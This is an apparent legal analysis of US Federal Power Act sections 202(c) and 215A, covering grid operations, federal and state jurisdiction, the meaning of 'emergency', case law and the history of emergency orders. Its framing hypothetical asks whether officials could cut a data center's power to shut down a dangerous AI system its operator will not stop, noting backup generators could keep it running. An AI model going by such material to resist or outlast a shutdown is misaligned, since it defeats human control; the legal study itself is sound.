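# The scope of "emergency" in Federal Power Act sections 202(c) and 215A, and whether either permits cutting power to stop an outside threat

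## The two statutes and the question of cutting power on purpose

Two provisions of the Federal Power Act, the main US law regulating electricity, let the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders for the power system. Section 202(c) dates from 1935, and most of its wording concerns shortages. When demand jumps or fuel runs out, the Secretary can require companies to connect their lines, run their plants and deliver power. Section 215A was added in 2015 by the FAST Act, a transportation law, and covers solar storms and attacks on the grid.

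Secretaries of Energy have used section 202(c) mainly to get through bad weather. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* lists 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, and 23 of them were weather events such as hurricanes, heat waves and winter storms. The orders were meant to keep electricity flowing. Neither statute explicitly addresses whether the government could use the same powers to cut off one customer's electricity because of a danger unrelated to the grid.

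### From the power plant to the data center

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage, which reduces losses over long distances, and travels along transmission lines to a substation. Transformers there lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power to the customer's meter. The Environmental Protection Agency describes the same steps. Many companies own parts of this system. The country has around 3,000 local distribution providers, according to *Where does electricity come from?*, an explainer from National Grid, a utility that serves parts of New York and Massachusetts. A very large customer, such as a big data center, may bypass the distribution lines and take power from a high-voltage line through its own substation. In either case, a utility's staff can de-energize the site by opening circuit breakers between the customer and the grid.

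The grid also needs an operator to match the power going in with the power coming out, second by second. The Department of Energy's *How it Works* uses the technical name for these operators, balancing authorities, and counts more than 60 of them. Some are utilities. The largest are regional organizations such as PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, MISO in the middle of the country and ERCOT in most of Texas. These regional organizations own no power plants or lines, do not serve households or businesses directly and are not part of any government. PJM cannot switch off a data center itself, but it can tell the utility to do so.

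Grid operators give that kind of instruction when supply falls short of demand, which makes the frequency of the current drop. Below a certain frequency, many generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves. This removes more supply and lowers the frequency further, and the cascade can black out the whole grid. Utilities interrupt it by load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In February 2021, after extreme cold had knocked out power plants in Texas, ERCOT had its member utilities cut customers off in rotation over three days. MISO and its neighbor SPP shed load briefly in the same storm.

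Before that point, the industry works through a scale of Energy Emergency Alerts. At level 1, according to the Department of Energy, the grid operator typically calls on every available source of power, including imports, regardless of cost. At level 2, it reduces power to large industrial customers that have agreed to this by contract and asks everyone else to use less. At level 3 (EEA 3), the cuts extend to customers who have not agreed to them. The grid operator tells each utility how much load to drop, and the utility disconnects circuits, usually sparing those that feed hospitals and water treatment plants.

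The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), an emergency order to PJM from that May, gives the rules for declaring an alert. Only a reliability coordinator, the body with the widest view of its part of the grid, may declare one, and in PJM's region that is PJM itself. The coordinator may go straight to level 3 if conditions warrant it, but a grid operator that requests level 3 must already have brought all the generation it can online and used any agreements it has with customers to reduce demand.

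So cutting off customers on purpose is an ordinary, if unwelcome, part of running a grid, but load shedding is done for a different reason than the cutoff at issue here. When a grid operator needs 500 megawatts of relief, it matters little which customers lose power, provided the circuits are in the right place and serve no hospital, and the operator does not consider anything those customers have done.

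### Federal and state authority

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, gives the federal government authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and its sale at wholesale, which the Act defines as sale for resale. It leaves power plants, local distribution lines and retail sales to the states. A data center that buys electricity from its local utility to run its computers is a retail customer, however large its bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) tells consumers in its guide that state and local regulators oversee retail purchases.

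Section 201 denies federal jurisdiction over generating plants and local distribution facilities "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the relevant parts of the Act. Section 202(c) plainly falls within that exception in part, since it lets the federal government order a power plant to run, but how far it reaches into local distribution and service to retail customers is less clear. The policy statement at the start of section 201 confines federal regulation to matters that the states do not regulate. In *Connecticut Light & Power Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court treated that statement as relevant when a specific provision carrying out the policy is ambiguous. A utility or state that wanted to resist a federal order to disconnect a retail customer would start with the policy statement.

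The two emergency powers also differ in how an exemption in section 201 affects them. That section exempts state and city governments, the utilities they own and many electric cooperatives from this part of the Act unless a provision refers to them specifically. It then lists sections that apply to the entities they describe despite the exemption, and the list includes section 215A but not section 202(c). A data center that buys from a city-owned utility might therefore have an extra argument against a 202(c) order that it would not have against a 215A order.

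ERCOT's grid lies within Texas, so FERC does not oversee its markets, but the Department of Energy has still issued 202(c) orders there. The shortest one that the Congressional Research Service found ran for four hours on each of two days during a heat wave in September 2023. It let 17 generating units exceed pollution limits if reliability required it, and the power industry has little reason to challenge an order of that kind.

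Data centers have put new strain on the division between federal and state authority. In June 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quoted FERC commissioner David LaCerte as saying that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to deal with its concerns about large loads. Four months later, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, which wanted to be able to curtail large customers that do not bring matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC found this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. FERC treated a rule for curtailing data centers as a state matter, though it was applying its ordinary powers, and an emergency order would rest on different statutory language.

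### Who holds the emergency power

The Secretary of Energy, not FERC, holds the emergency power in section 202(c). The text gives the power to "the Commission", which a reader could easily take to mean FERC. In 1935 it meant the Federal Power Commission, which Congress abolished in 1977 when it created the Department of Energy. The U.S. Code's *General transfers* provision gives the old commission's functions to the Secretary, except those that the same law gives to FERC. FERC's functions include authority over electricity rates and over the interconnection of utilities' systems, "other than emergency interconnection". The transfer took effect on October 1, 1977. Congress never corrected the wording of section 202(c), so the Department of Energy still explains the change in a footnote to its orders.

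The transfer moved this authority from a multi-member commission to a single cabinet officer who answers to the President. FERC keeps a supporting role, mostly in financial matters. The May 2026 order, for instance, directed the affected parties to file any necessary changes to their rates and terms with FERC.

### The statutes side by side

Section 215A uses some terms that section 202(c) does not. Critical electric infrastructure means parts of the bulk power system (broadly, the high-voltage network and the plants that feed it) whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Defense critical electric infrastructure is equipment that serves a designated defense facility but is owned and operated by someone else. The Electric Reliability Organization, currently the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), is the private body that writes and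 enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision. NERC delegates some enforcement to regional entities. The table follows the U.S. Code text of both sections.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1935, with amendments in 2015 | 2015 |
| Who must find the emergency | The Secretary of Energy; in wartime the statute requires no finding | The President, in a written directive or determination to the Secretary |
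| What kinds of event count | War; a sudden rise in demand; a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants; "other causes" | A grid security emergency: a listed kind of attack, or a solar storm, that harms or imminently threatens grid reliability |
| What the Secretary may order | Temporary connections of facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity | Emergency measures needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical or defense critical electric infrastructure |
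| Against whom | The statute names no one; orders have gone to grid operators, utilities and plant owners | The Electric Reliability Organization, regional entities, and any owner, user or operator of critical or defense critical electric infrastructure |
| For how long | No general limit; 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | 15 days, renewable if the President makes a new written determination each time |

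Both sections let the Secretary act without notice or a hearing. Under 202(c), the Secretary can also act at any time without an application, according to *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*, the web page where the Department of Energy posts its orders. Section 215A requires more steps. Its procedures, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), start only once the Secretary receives the President's written finding, and the President must also promptly notify the responsible committees of Congress.

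The two sections leave room for interpretation in different places. Section 202(c) has an open-ended phrase in its list of events, but only a short list of verbs describing what an order may require. Under section 215A, the President must find that the facts meet a closed definition, and the Secretary may then order "emergency measures". The section does not list these measures, but their purpose must be the reliability of the grid.

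### The question

Suppose the federal government concludes that an AI system running in a company's large data center is dangerous, and the company will not or cannot shut it down. The grid has ample reserves, no alert is in force, and no attack is under way. Officials want the local utility to cut power to the data center and keep it off. May the Secretary of Energy order that under section 202(c) or section 215A?

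The danger in this example is an outside threat, meaning one that neither arises in the power system nor acts on it. The case is hard because the grid is healthy. If the AI system were breaking into the control computers of power plants, the government could point to the kind of attack on the grid that section 215A covers. If the data center were drawing so much power that the region ran short, section 202(c) would apply on its most familiar ground.

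Under either statute, the Secretary can lawfully order a shutdown to stop an outside threat only if the answer to each of two legal questions is yes. The trigger question is whether the threat counts as an emergency under the statute. The remedy question is whether the statute lets the Secretary order power cut off. An argument about one question can easily be mistaken for an argument about the other.

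Whether there is an emergency and whether the statute authorizes cutting power are separate questions, and the answer to either can be yes while the other is no. Suppose a heat wave leaves PJM short of power and the Secretary orders one named data center off the grid. The shortage is as clear a trigger as any in section 202(c), so the dispute would be over whether authority to require "delivery" includes authority to forbid it. Now suppose a court read "other causes" broadly enough to include a dangerous computer system. The government would have its emergency but would still need statutory language authorizing disconnection. The two questions are connected because a 202(c) order must, in the Secretary's judgment, "best meet the emergency", so what counts as the emergency affects which orders make sense.

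Data centers commonly have their own generators or batteries for use when the grid fails. The Department of Energy puts the backup generation at data centers and other large customers' sites at tens of gigawatts. If an order bound only the utility, the backup generators at many sites would start and the computers would keep running. To shut the system down, the Secretary would also have to forbid the data center's owner to generate power on the premises, and the statute would have to permit both orders.

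## What counts as an emergency under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) allows the Secretary of Energy to issue an order in two situations. The first is "[d]uring the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged". The second is whenever the Secretary determines that "an emergency exists by reason of" a sudden increase in demand for electricity; a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants; or "other causes".

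A listed cause must result in an emergency, a term the section does not define. If the grid has power to spare, a hot afternoon can suddenly increase demand without creating an emergency. In peacetime, then, the Secretary must be able to identify an emergency as well as a cause.

### War

In wartime the Secretary can act without determining that electricity is short or that any other listed cause of an emergency exists, because the section makes war and emergency alternatives. The section does not define "war" either. It refers to a war in which the country is "engaged", which is broader than a war that Congress has declared, so a Secretary could argue that a large undeclared conflict qualifies.

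This route grew out of the First World War. *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how munitions work caused shortages and rolling blackouts in Niagara Falls, Buffalo and Pittsburgh. In 1919 the Secretary of War had Colonel Charles Keller investigate, and Keller found that some regions had unused power while others ran out. He recommended lines to connect them. He also reported that factories around Niagara Falls had used up the surplus power by 1915, when the orders came from the British, French and Russian governments. The United States did not enter the war until 1917, so the 1915 Niagara shortage would have been covered by a clause about sudden increases in demand but not by a war clause like the one in section 202(c).

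Before section 202(c), Congress had granted a much broader wartime power over energy. The Food and Fuel Control Act of 1917 let President Wilson establish government control over fuel and other necessities. The Fuel Administration, which grew out of the act, worked to limit coal consumption through measures such as "Heatless Mondays", a weekly ban on heating certain buildings. The War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, asked for a bill giving the president similar centralized control over existing electric infrastructure, but Congress did not pass it. Section 202(c), enacted 17 years after that bill, contains no general power of control.

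Section 202(c) also somewhat limits what the Secretary can order during a war. In war or peace, the order must be one that in the Secretary's judgment "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Secretary can issue a wartime order without first determining that an emergency exists, so "the emergency" in that case presumably means the war itself. Judges have assumed as much in passing. In *Otter Tail Power Company v. Federal Power Commission*, Judge Vogel (1970) described a power to react to "a war or national disaster" and maintain electrical service "during such emergency". Judge Pillard wrote of "times of war or other 'emergency' situations" in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), which ruled against an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open. Neither case involved a wartime order.

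Treating the war itself as "the emergency" fits the text better than reading the phrase to mean a power shortage in every case. Under the shortage reading, war would only relieve the Secretary of having to formally find a shortage, so the war clause would have very little effect. The Michigan ruling gives that reading some support, although the court was not considering a war. Without distinguishing the two routes, it held that the department may use section 202(c) only when it can point to a threat of serious harm "from inadequate electricity supply".

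In wartime, an order must still help meet the emergency, but this limit is loose. An order sending power to a munitions plant helps meet a war even if everyone else in the region has enough. An order against a data center would need some connection to the war, such as the enemy using its computers. The Secretary could not use a war to justify shutting down a dangerous AI system unconnected with the fighting, because doing so would not meet the emergency.

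### Sudden demand and shortages

Of the listed causes, only the increase in demand has to be "sudden". The list sets no time limit for shortages, and the government has relied on this. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was about to close, to stay available. Opponents objected that no shortage was imminent. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) answered that this objection made no sense for a shortage of facilities. Some retired plants cannot restart within days, so if the Secretary waited until a blackout was imminent, they could not be brought back in time.

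The opponents found the time limit in the word "emergency" instead. According to the environmental groups' brief, published by Earthjustice (2025), the section covers only an "imminent, unexpected shortage of electricity". The department has a fair point about how long a plant takes to restart, but that supports acting early only when a shortage is really coming. It does not make every tight forecast an emergency, and the appeals court held that the risk must be one that "calls for immediate action".

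The list includes generation and transmission facilities but not local distribution lines. If a storm brings down the poles in one town while the power plants and high-voltage lines keep working, there is no shortage of listed facilities. To find an emergency, the Secretary would have to treat the outage as a shortage of electricity or rely on "other causes".

For fuel and water, the department has published numbers, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981). A utility may count as short if, without federal action, it expects to fall at least 10 percent below its normal daily energy needs, or to be unable to meet its normal peak. The department also looks at conditions such as these:

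| Resource | Condition that points to a shortage |
|---|---|
| Coal | Stocks at 30 days of normal use or less, and still falling |
| Oil | Stocks at 15 days of normal use or less, and still falling |
| Natural gas | Deliveries 20 percent below normal requirements, with no improvement expected within 30 days |
| Nuclear fuel | Late deliveries that will extend a refueling shutdown by more than 30 days |
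| Water | Levels low enough to endanger future power supply, with no improvement expected soon |

These are guidelines, and a utility with larger stocks may still apply. They all measure the supply of electricity or of what is needed to generate it, and none concerns how customers use the power.

### "Or other causes"

In peacetime, a Secretary who wanted to treat an outside threat as an emergency would have to rely on the words "other causes" at the end of the list, because such a threat is neither a surge in demand nor a shortage.

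On the broad reading, any cause qualifies if the Secretary determines that an emergency exists. The Department of Energy came close to this reading in its 2025 order. It divided the statute's list into three categories of emergency, with "other causes" as a separate category, and described the categories as examples. It argued that the statute contains no further requirement. The department also rejected the dictionary definitions of "emergency" that its opponents cited, arguing that a dictionary could not limit discretion that Congress had expressly given to the Secretary.

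For support it relied on *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979). The commission had suspended trading in a wheat futures contract, citing shortages of transport and warehouse space and possible manipulation. The Board of Trade sued, arguing that there was no emergency. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, concluded that Congress had left such judgments to the commission's expertise. That reasoning helps the Secretary of Energy in a dispute about how severe a shortage has to be. It helps less with an outside threat, because the commission was judging a problem in the markets it specialized in, and the Secretary has no comparable claim to expertise about whether an AI system is dangerous.

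The narrow reading relies on a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When a general term follows a list of specific ones, courts often limit the general term to things like those listed. For example, a license to sell "apples, pears, plums or other goods" at a market probably doesn't cover used cars. The causes listed in section 202(c) are all ways that demand for electricity can exceed supply. Under this rule, "other causes" would include a hurricane, a sabotaged substation or a court order closing a power plant, if it left people short of power. The phrase would not include a dangerous computer system on a grid that was working normally.

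The phrase "other causes" can add something to the list without covering every danger in the country. A grid can have enough generation and still be unstable, and storms can wreck distribution lines, which the list of facilities omits. A reasonable objection to a narrow reading is that the list already includes "a shortage of electric energy", however the shortage came about. If "other causes" means only other causes of a shortage, it seems to add nothing, and courts dislike readings that make words redundant. But the drafters may simply have included the phrase to avoid disputes with utilities over which listed cause applied to a particular blackout.

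The Michigan attorney general's argument against the Campbell order did not depend on *ejusdem generis*. As the department quoted her, she accepted that the section allows "some measure of flexibility" about what may cause an emergency, including causes that Congress did not list, but she argued that the circumstances still had to be extraordinary. The environmental groups' brief comes closer to using the canon. It paraphrases the statute with the word "like" before "emergency", so that a peacetime emergency has to resemble a wartime one.

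Michigan's concession shows that the broad reading settles little by itself. Even if "other causes" means any cause, the Secretary still has to say what the cause has brought about. "Emergency" could mean at least three things here: a shortage of electricity, any danger to the power system, or any danger to the public. An outside threat, by definition, is an emergency only in the third sense.

That last meaning is the hardest to defend. It would let the Secretary of Energy declare an emergency over an epidemic or a bank run, and a list of electricity problems would be an odd way for Congress to grant such a power. The department has not gone that far. In the same order where it claims wide latitude, it describes the section as a response to "emergencies posing dire threats to the Nation's electric infrastructure". In practice, it has also cited "other causes" alongside shortages. The Campbell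 order cited shortages of electricity and generating facilities along with other causes. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) for Eddystone, a plant in PJM's region, quotes a similar finding: a shortage of facilities, "resource adequacy concerns, and other causes". Resource adequacy means having enough power supply to meet expected demand, so those concerns are also about supply.

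An emergency can start outside the power system and still qualify. Suppose a river floods a town that has enough electricity for ordinary purposes, and the town needs a temporary line to run extra pumps. Even the narrow reading can cover this case, because the town lacks power at the pumps. A dangerous AI system presents the opposite problem, because officials would object to the data center having electricity.

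### The 1935 committee report

The Senate committee that reported on the bill in 1935, as quoted by Earthjustice, explained the section by recalling a "serious power shortage" during the First World War. It also wrote of "similar crises", including "[d]rought and other natural emergencies". Drought fits the statutory list closely because low rivers leave hydroelectric dams and some other plants without the water they need.

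One side in a lawsuit chose these fragments, and a committee report is not law. "Natural emergencies" is also broader than "shortage". Still, a court had read the same report similarly long before the coal plant litigation. In *Richmond Power & Light v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Robinson (1978) cited it when he concluded that the section deals with demand exceeding supply.

His opinion also recounts that an early version of the bill would have required every utility to transmit electricity for anyone who made a reasonable request, and would have let the Federal Power Commission order such transmission whenever it was "necessary or desirable in the public interest". Congress dropped both provisions to preserve what the committee called "the voluntary action of the utilities". If "other causes" covered anything a regulator considered urgent, the emergency section would restore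 much of the compulsory power Congress had just removed.

### The Energy Department's 1981 definition

In August 1981 the department adopted its own definition, which is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The department listed many possible causes, including equipment breakdowns, weather, acts of God, a sudden increase in demand, trouble obtaining fuel, and a regulatory action that bans the use of a power facility. Whatever the cause, the emergency itself must be a lack of electricity. A data center running normally on a grid with ample reserves therefore does not meet this definition, however dangerous its computers are.

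The department also says that long periods of insufficient supply caused by poor planning, or by a failure to build, "can result in an emergency". In such cases, however, it expects the utility to make "firm arrangements" to cover the gap until new facilities are ready, so that no continuing emergency order is needed. Utilities therefore have to solve their long-term problems themselves, and a federal order is at most a temporary measure. When the Department of Energy defended the Campbell order in 2025, it quoted the sentence about poor planning and left out the one about firm arrangements.

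The rules for applications follow the same idea. A utility must show that without more power it cannot adequately serve its firm customers, whose supply it has no contractual right to interrupt. It must also describe what it has done to reduce load and obtain power voluntarily. If the only problem is a price dispute between two companies, the department generally will not find an emergency unless a loss of service is imminent.

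It is disputed how far the definition restrains the Secretary. The department argued in 2025 that a regulation cannot supersede the discretion that Congress gave the Secretary. The wording partly supports the department's position, because it defines "emergency" only "as used herein", and much of what follows concerns applications from utilities. But the regulations also provide for actions that the department starts "on its own motion", so it is difficult to confine the definition to applications. They also list municipalities and cooperatives among the bodies that section 202(c) covers, so a city-owned utility that claimed the exemption in section 201 would have to argue that the department had misread the Act.

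### Otter Tail: a shortage that people could see coming

Two older appellate decisions discuss the meaning of the section, though neither court was reviewing an emergency order.

Otter Tail Power Company served small towns in western Minnesota and the eastern Dakotas. One of them, the village of Elbow Lake, left in 1966 to generate its own power. It had two generators, each able to produce up to 1,250 kilowatts, and it ran one while keeping the other in reserve. The village's peak load was 1,120 kilowatts in the first year and 1,245 in the second, 5 kilowatts below the limit of one generator. Above that limit, the village would have needed both generators at once, and a breakdown when demand was high could have left some residents without power.

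Elbow Lake first asked the Federal Power Commission for help under section 202(c), then changed its application to section 202(b), which lets the commission order utilities to connect after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The commission ordered a temporary connection for use only if the village's supply failed. Otter Tail Power argued that the commission could order temporary connections only under section 202(c), and that it could not order this one because the village faced no emergency.

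The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, rejected this in 1970. Judge Vogel explained that section 202(c) lets the commission act at once, without notice or a hearing, when a war or disaster strikes. Section 202(b) is for a crisis that is likely to develop in the foreseeable future but does not require immediate action. Elbow Lake's growing load was "just the type of situation" for a section 202(b) hearing.

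The decision therefore settles that the commission could deal with a foreseeable shortage under section 202(b), and that a connection does not fall under section 202(c) merely because it is temporary. Its account of an emergency carries less weight, because nobody had asked the court to uphold an emergency order. The phrase "national disaster" is Vogel's own and does not match the statute, under which a local shortage can be enough. His footnote quoting section 202(c) omits most of the list, including "other causes". A Secretary facing a dangerous AI system might quote "national disaster", but in Vogel's sentence the purpose of acting is "to maintain electrical service".

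The Department of Energy correctly said in 2025 that the case did not directly limit the Secretary's discretion, but it wrongly described the case as a dispute about permanent interconnection. The connection was temporary, and the court expressly rejected the idea that section 202(b) covers only permanent ones.

### Richmond: enough power, from the wrong fuel

The other case came out of the 1973 oil embargo. New England's power plants burned a lot of oil, while utilities elsewhere had spare coal-fired plants. In November 1973 the Federal Power Commission asked utilities to send electricity from the coal regions to those short of oil, which became known as "coal by wire". The New England Power Pool, a group of connected utilities, doubted that utilities would voluntarily send enough. In January 1974 it asked the commission to use section 202(c) to compel utilities east of the Mississippi with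 spare capacity to supply it.

The commission ordered those utilities to report their spare capacity and called a conference. After five meetings the parties had largely agreed on terms, and the power pool asked to withdraw its request. The commission allowed the withdrawal in August 1974 and found that the situation did not justify emergency powers. Richmond Power & Light, an Indiana utility with coal power to sell, and Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts congressman, took the matter to court.

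They argued that New England had never received all the power it asked for. Robinson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted the commission's answer that the embargo had done less damage than people feared, volunteers had supplied the equivalent of 1.3 million barrels of oil, and the power pool had never had to interrupt service.

They also argued that dependence on foreign oil was itself a continuing emergency. This argument is closer to the outside-threat problem because the danger they described was economic and strategic, and electricity was still being supplied. Robinson replied that section 202(c) is "aimed at situations in which demand for electricity exceeds supply", not those in which supply is adequate but the means of fueling it "is in disfavor". Supply is also adequate in the data center example, where the objection is to one customer's use of it, so a utility fighting a shutdown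 order could make nearly the same argument.

Robinson also wrote that the section refers to "temporary" emergencies, but in the text he reproduced, "temporary" describes the connections the commission may order. This slip does not affect his point about supply and demand, which rests on the nature of the listed causes and on the 1935 report.

In a footnote that bears on the requirement that an order "serve the public interest", Robinson doubted that energy independence was within the commission's jurisdiction. He relied on *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat "public interest" in a regulatory statute as "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute, and for the Federal Power Commission the main purpose was plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices. On that approach, the public's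 interest in safety from a dangerous computer system would not be enough to bring a shutdown within section 202(c).

The case is still a weaker precedent than its language suggests. The commission had refused to declare an emergency, and the court held only that the refusal was reasonable, saying it was "constrained to defer" to the commission's interpretation. It did not have to decide whether a commission that wanted to act could have read the section more broadly. The Department of Energy made that point when it defended the Campbell order. The commission had also argued that courts could not review its determination because the statute left the matter entirely to its discretion, but Robinson did not address that argument because the commission won on other grounds.

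## How the emergency power was used from 1935 to Winter Storm Uri

The orders are better evidence of what regulators thought section 202(c) allowed than the Otter Tail and Richmond decisions are, but the older orders are hard to find. The Department of Energy's website covers only the years since 2000. *The New Reliability Override* (Rolsma 2025) catalogs the earlier uses, and the Congressional Research Service draws on that catalog for its count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War.

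The wartime figure is approximate. *The President and the Power Grid*, which draws on the same catalog, also gives 22, but its table has 21 entries for the war years. The entries include a declaration of emergency, a recommendation to the public and a change to a Niagara Falls hydroelectric company's license.

### The Second World War

The earliest entries date from June 1941, almost six years after Congress passed the section. The Southeast relied heavily on hydroelectric dams, and it was short of rain just as aluminum plants and other defense industries were expanding. Time magazine reported that the year's rainfall was half of normal and that some of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reservoirs were down 60 percent. Leland Olds, who chaired the Federal Power Commission, expected the region to be a million kilowatts short before the end of the year.

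In June 1941, the commission declared an emergency, citing "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" for defense production, and issued ten orders the same day. Such an increase is the first cause of emergency listed in the statute. The commission could not yet use the war clause because the United States did not enter the war until December. *The President and the Power Grid* includes a table with 21 entries for the war years, but 14 of them come from before that December, so most of what it counts as wartime use was legally peacetime use.

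One of the June orders required a new 100,000-volt circuit between a Duke Power substation and one belonging to the Carolina Aluminum Company. Another required Carolina Aluminum to generate and deliver a continuous supply of electricity from its own hydroelectric plants to keep aluminum production as high as possible. The commission was thus already willing in 1941 to give a manufacturer orders about its own power plants, but it ordered the company to run them, not shut them down.

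In November 1941 the commission directed electric companies in the region to deliver up to 10,000 kilowatts for the Pittsburgh Metallurgical Company, which made war materials. Of the wartime orders, this one comes closest to choosing between customers. As described in the table, it named only the customer that would receive the power. A lawyer defending a shutdown order could still argue that the commission was already deciding who would go without, because when power is short, supplying one factory leaves less for others.

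Most of the remaining wartime orders linked one system to another. In December 1941 the commission ordered a connection between Virginia and Maryland, partly because of demand from a new War Department office building, presumably the Pentagon. In February 1943 it ordered the Washington Water Power Company to send power to the federal Bonneville Power Administration for military facilities. Two orders from May 1942 required the cities of Gainesville and Jacksonville, Florida, and Florida Power & Light to build lines and connect their systems. The Department of Energy could cite the Florida orders if a city-owned utility claims that section 201 exempts it from 202(c) orders, since the commission was giving cities such orders within seven years of the Act.

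The commission also asked public and private users across the Southeast to use less electricity. It made the request in the same document in which it declared the June 1941 emergency, which was titled as a recommendation for curtailment. Time reported that commission staff and a large utility company, Commonwealth & Southern, were working out a rationing system to start on June 16, and that Atlanta had stopped playing baseball at night. In instructions on planning the power supply for defense, President Roosevelt also listed "curtailment of less essential loads" among the things officials should plan with the industry.

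In June 1941 the commission ordered companies to connect, generate and deliver power, but on the same day it only asked customers to use less. This division fits the verbs in section 202(c) fairly well. The commissioners may have doubted that they could order a cut in consumption, expected people to cooperate, or preferred to let the utilities choose which customers to cut. The published table doesn't show which explanation is right, so the episode is only weak evidence of how the commission read its powers.

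### Seven orders after the war

The commission used the section only seven more times before Congress abolished the agency. The table follows the list in *The President and the Power Grid*.

| Date and place | What had gone wrong | How long the order lasted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947, Pacific Northwest | Demand rose as the region returned to peacetime work | 8 years |
| April 1948, Texas | Construction delays, equipment failures and low hydroelectric output | 4 years and 8 months |
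| November 1951, Wisconsin and Illinois | Likely shortfalls in an area with many defense plants | 4 years and 9 months |
| August 1956, Wisconsin and Illinois | Little generation in reserve | 4 months |
| April 1966, Georgia | Several outages in Crisp County exposed weaknesses in its system | 5 years and 9 months |
| August 1967, Kentucky | Possible shortages in systems with no outside connection | No end date |
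| March 1972, Ohio | Possible shortages in systems with no outside connection | No end date |

All seven orders connected neighboring systems or enlarged a connection. The commission evidently interpreted the statute's phrase "temporary connections" loosely and was also lenient about urgency. The Kentucky and Ohio orders dealt with isolated systems that might run short of power, which was Elbow Lake's problem in the Otter Tail case. In 1970 Judge Vogel placed that kind of problem under section 202(b), but two years later the commission used section 202(c) to connect Cleveland's city-owned system with the neighboring private utility.

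A Secretary who wanted to keep an order in force for years could cite this history. It does not show what counts as an emergency outside the power system, because every case concerned people who might not get enough electricity.

Some of these orders benefited the companies. A utility that operates within one state can fall under federal regulation if it connects to a system that crosses state lines, and some utilities had arranged their business to avoid that. The Texas order and both Wisconsin orders let companies connect without changing their regulatory status. These orders served as legal permission for the companies, as in most of the modern cases.

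After the Cleveland order, nobody used section 202(c) for more than 28 years. The Department of Energy, which held the power for the last 23 of those years, issued its first order in December 2000.

### California, Long Island and the Gulf Coast

That order came on December 14, 2000, during the California energy crisis, when power plants were out of service, water was short and the wholesale market was volatile. The department required certain suppliers to generate, deliver and transmit power whenever California's grid operator asked. *The President and the Power Grid* gives the order's length as seven days, while the Congressional Research Service lists the crisis as one event, with the department's order extended into 2001. The order made companies supply customers they might otherwise have left short of power, which is roughly what Congress had in mind in 1935.

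The next two orders concerned a single transmission line, the Cross-Sound Cable between Connecticut and Long Island. In August 2002 the department, worried about Long Island's electricity supply, directed the cable's owner to operate it. That order lasted 47 days. On August 14, 2003, the day of the Northeast blackout, the department directed the grid operators of New York and New England to have the company operate the cable again, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE 202(c) Orders Issued Prior to 2020*. The sources again disagree about the length, with one giving 18 days and the other describing an event extended into 2004.

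The department also used the power after hurricanes, to allow temporary connections to ERCOT's grid, which has few links to its neighbors. In September 2005, after Hurricane Rita hit a region still suffering from Katrina, it authorized CenterPoint Energy, the Houston utility, to connect its lines to restore power to Entergy Gulf States, cooperatives and city utilities elsewhere in Texas. It did the same after Hurricane Ike in September 2008. The first order lasted 34 days and the second 48.

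The department issued a third order of this kind for Hurricane Laura in August 2020, and the order's full text appears in the Public Interest Organizations' *Exhibit to Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026). CenterPoint applied the day before the storm made landfall. It wanted to use an existing line between the towns of Dayton and Crosby, which the companies kept disconnected at both ends except in emergencies. Secretary Dan Brouillette signed the order the next afternoon, and it ran for 46 days.

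In the Laura order, Brouillette found an emergency "due to Hurricane Laura" without naming any of the shortages listed in section 202(c). Supporters of a broad reading could cite this as an emergency from "other causes". But his next sentence explained that the hurricane had left large areas without reliable electricity, which endangered life and health. That danger came from the loss of power, whereas an outside threat would endanger life in some other way, and cutting power would be the means of stopping it.

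The order also allowed connections "at transmission and distribution levels", starting at 12.5 kilovolts, a typical voltage for lines along local streets. That suggests the department believes its emergency power extends to local distribution, which section 201 normally leaves to the states. CenterPoint had no reason to challenge this view because it had asked for the connection, but a utility ordered to disconnect a local circuit against its wishes would have reason to.

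### The Potomac River plant and the 2015 amendment

On August 24, 2005, Mirant Corporation shut down its Potomac River plant in Alexandria, Virginia, across the river from Washington. The company's modeling had indicated that the plant was raising air pollution above national standards, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2006). The District of Columbia's utility regulator petitioned for a 202(c) order the same day.

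The department spent almost four months on the petition before issuing the order on December 20. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act section 202(c)* (2012), the department concluded that without the plant there was a reasonable possibility of an outage that would black out central Washington. With renewals, the order lasted 558 days.

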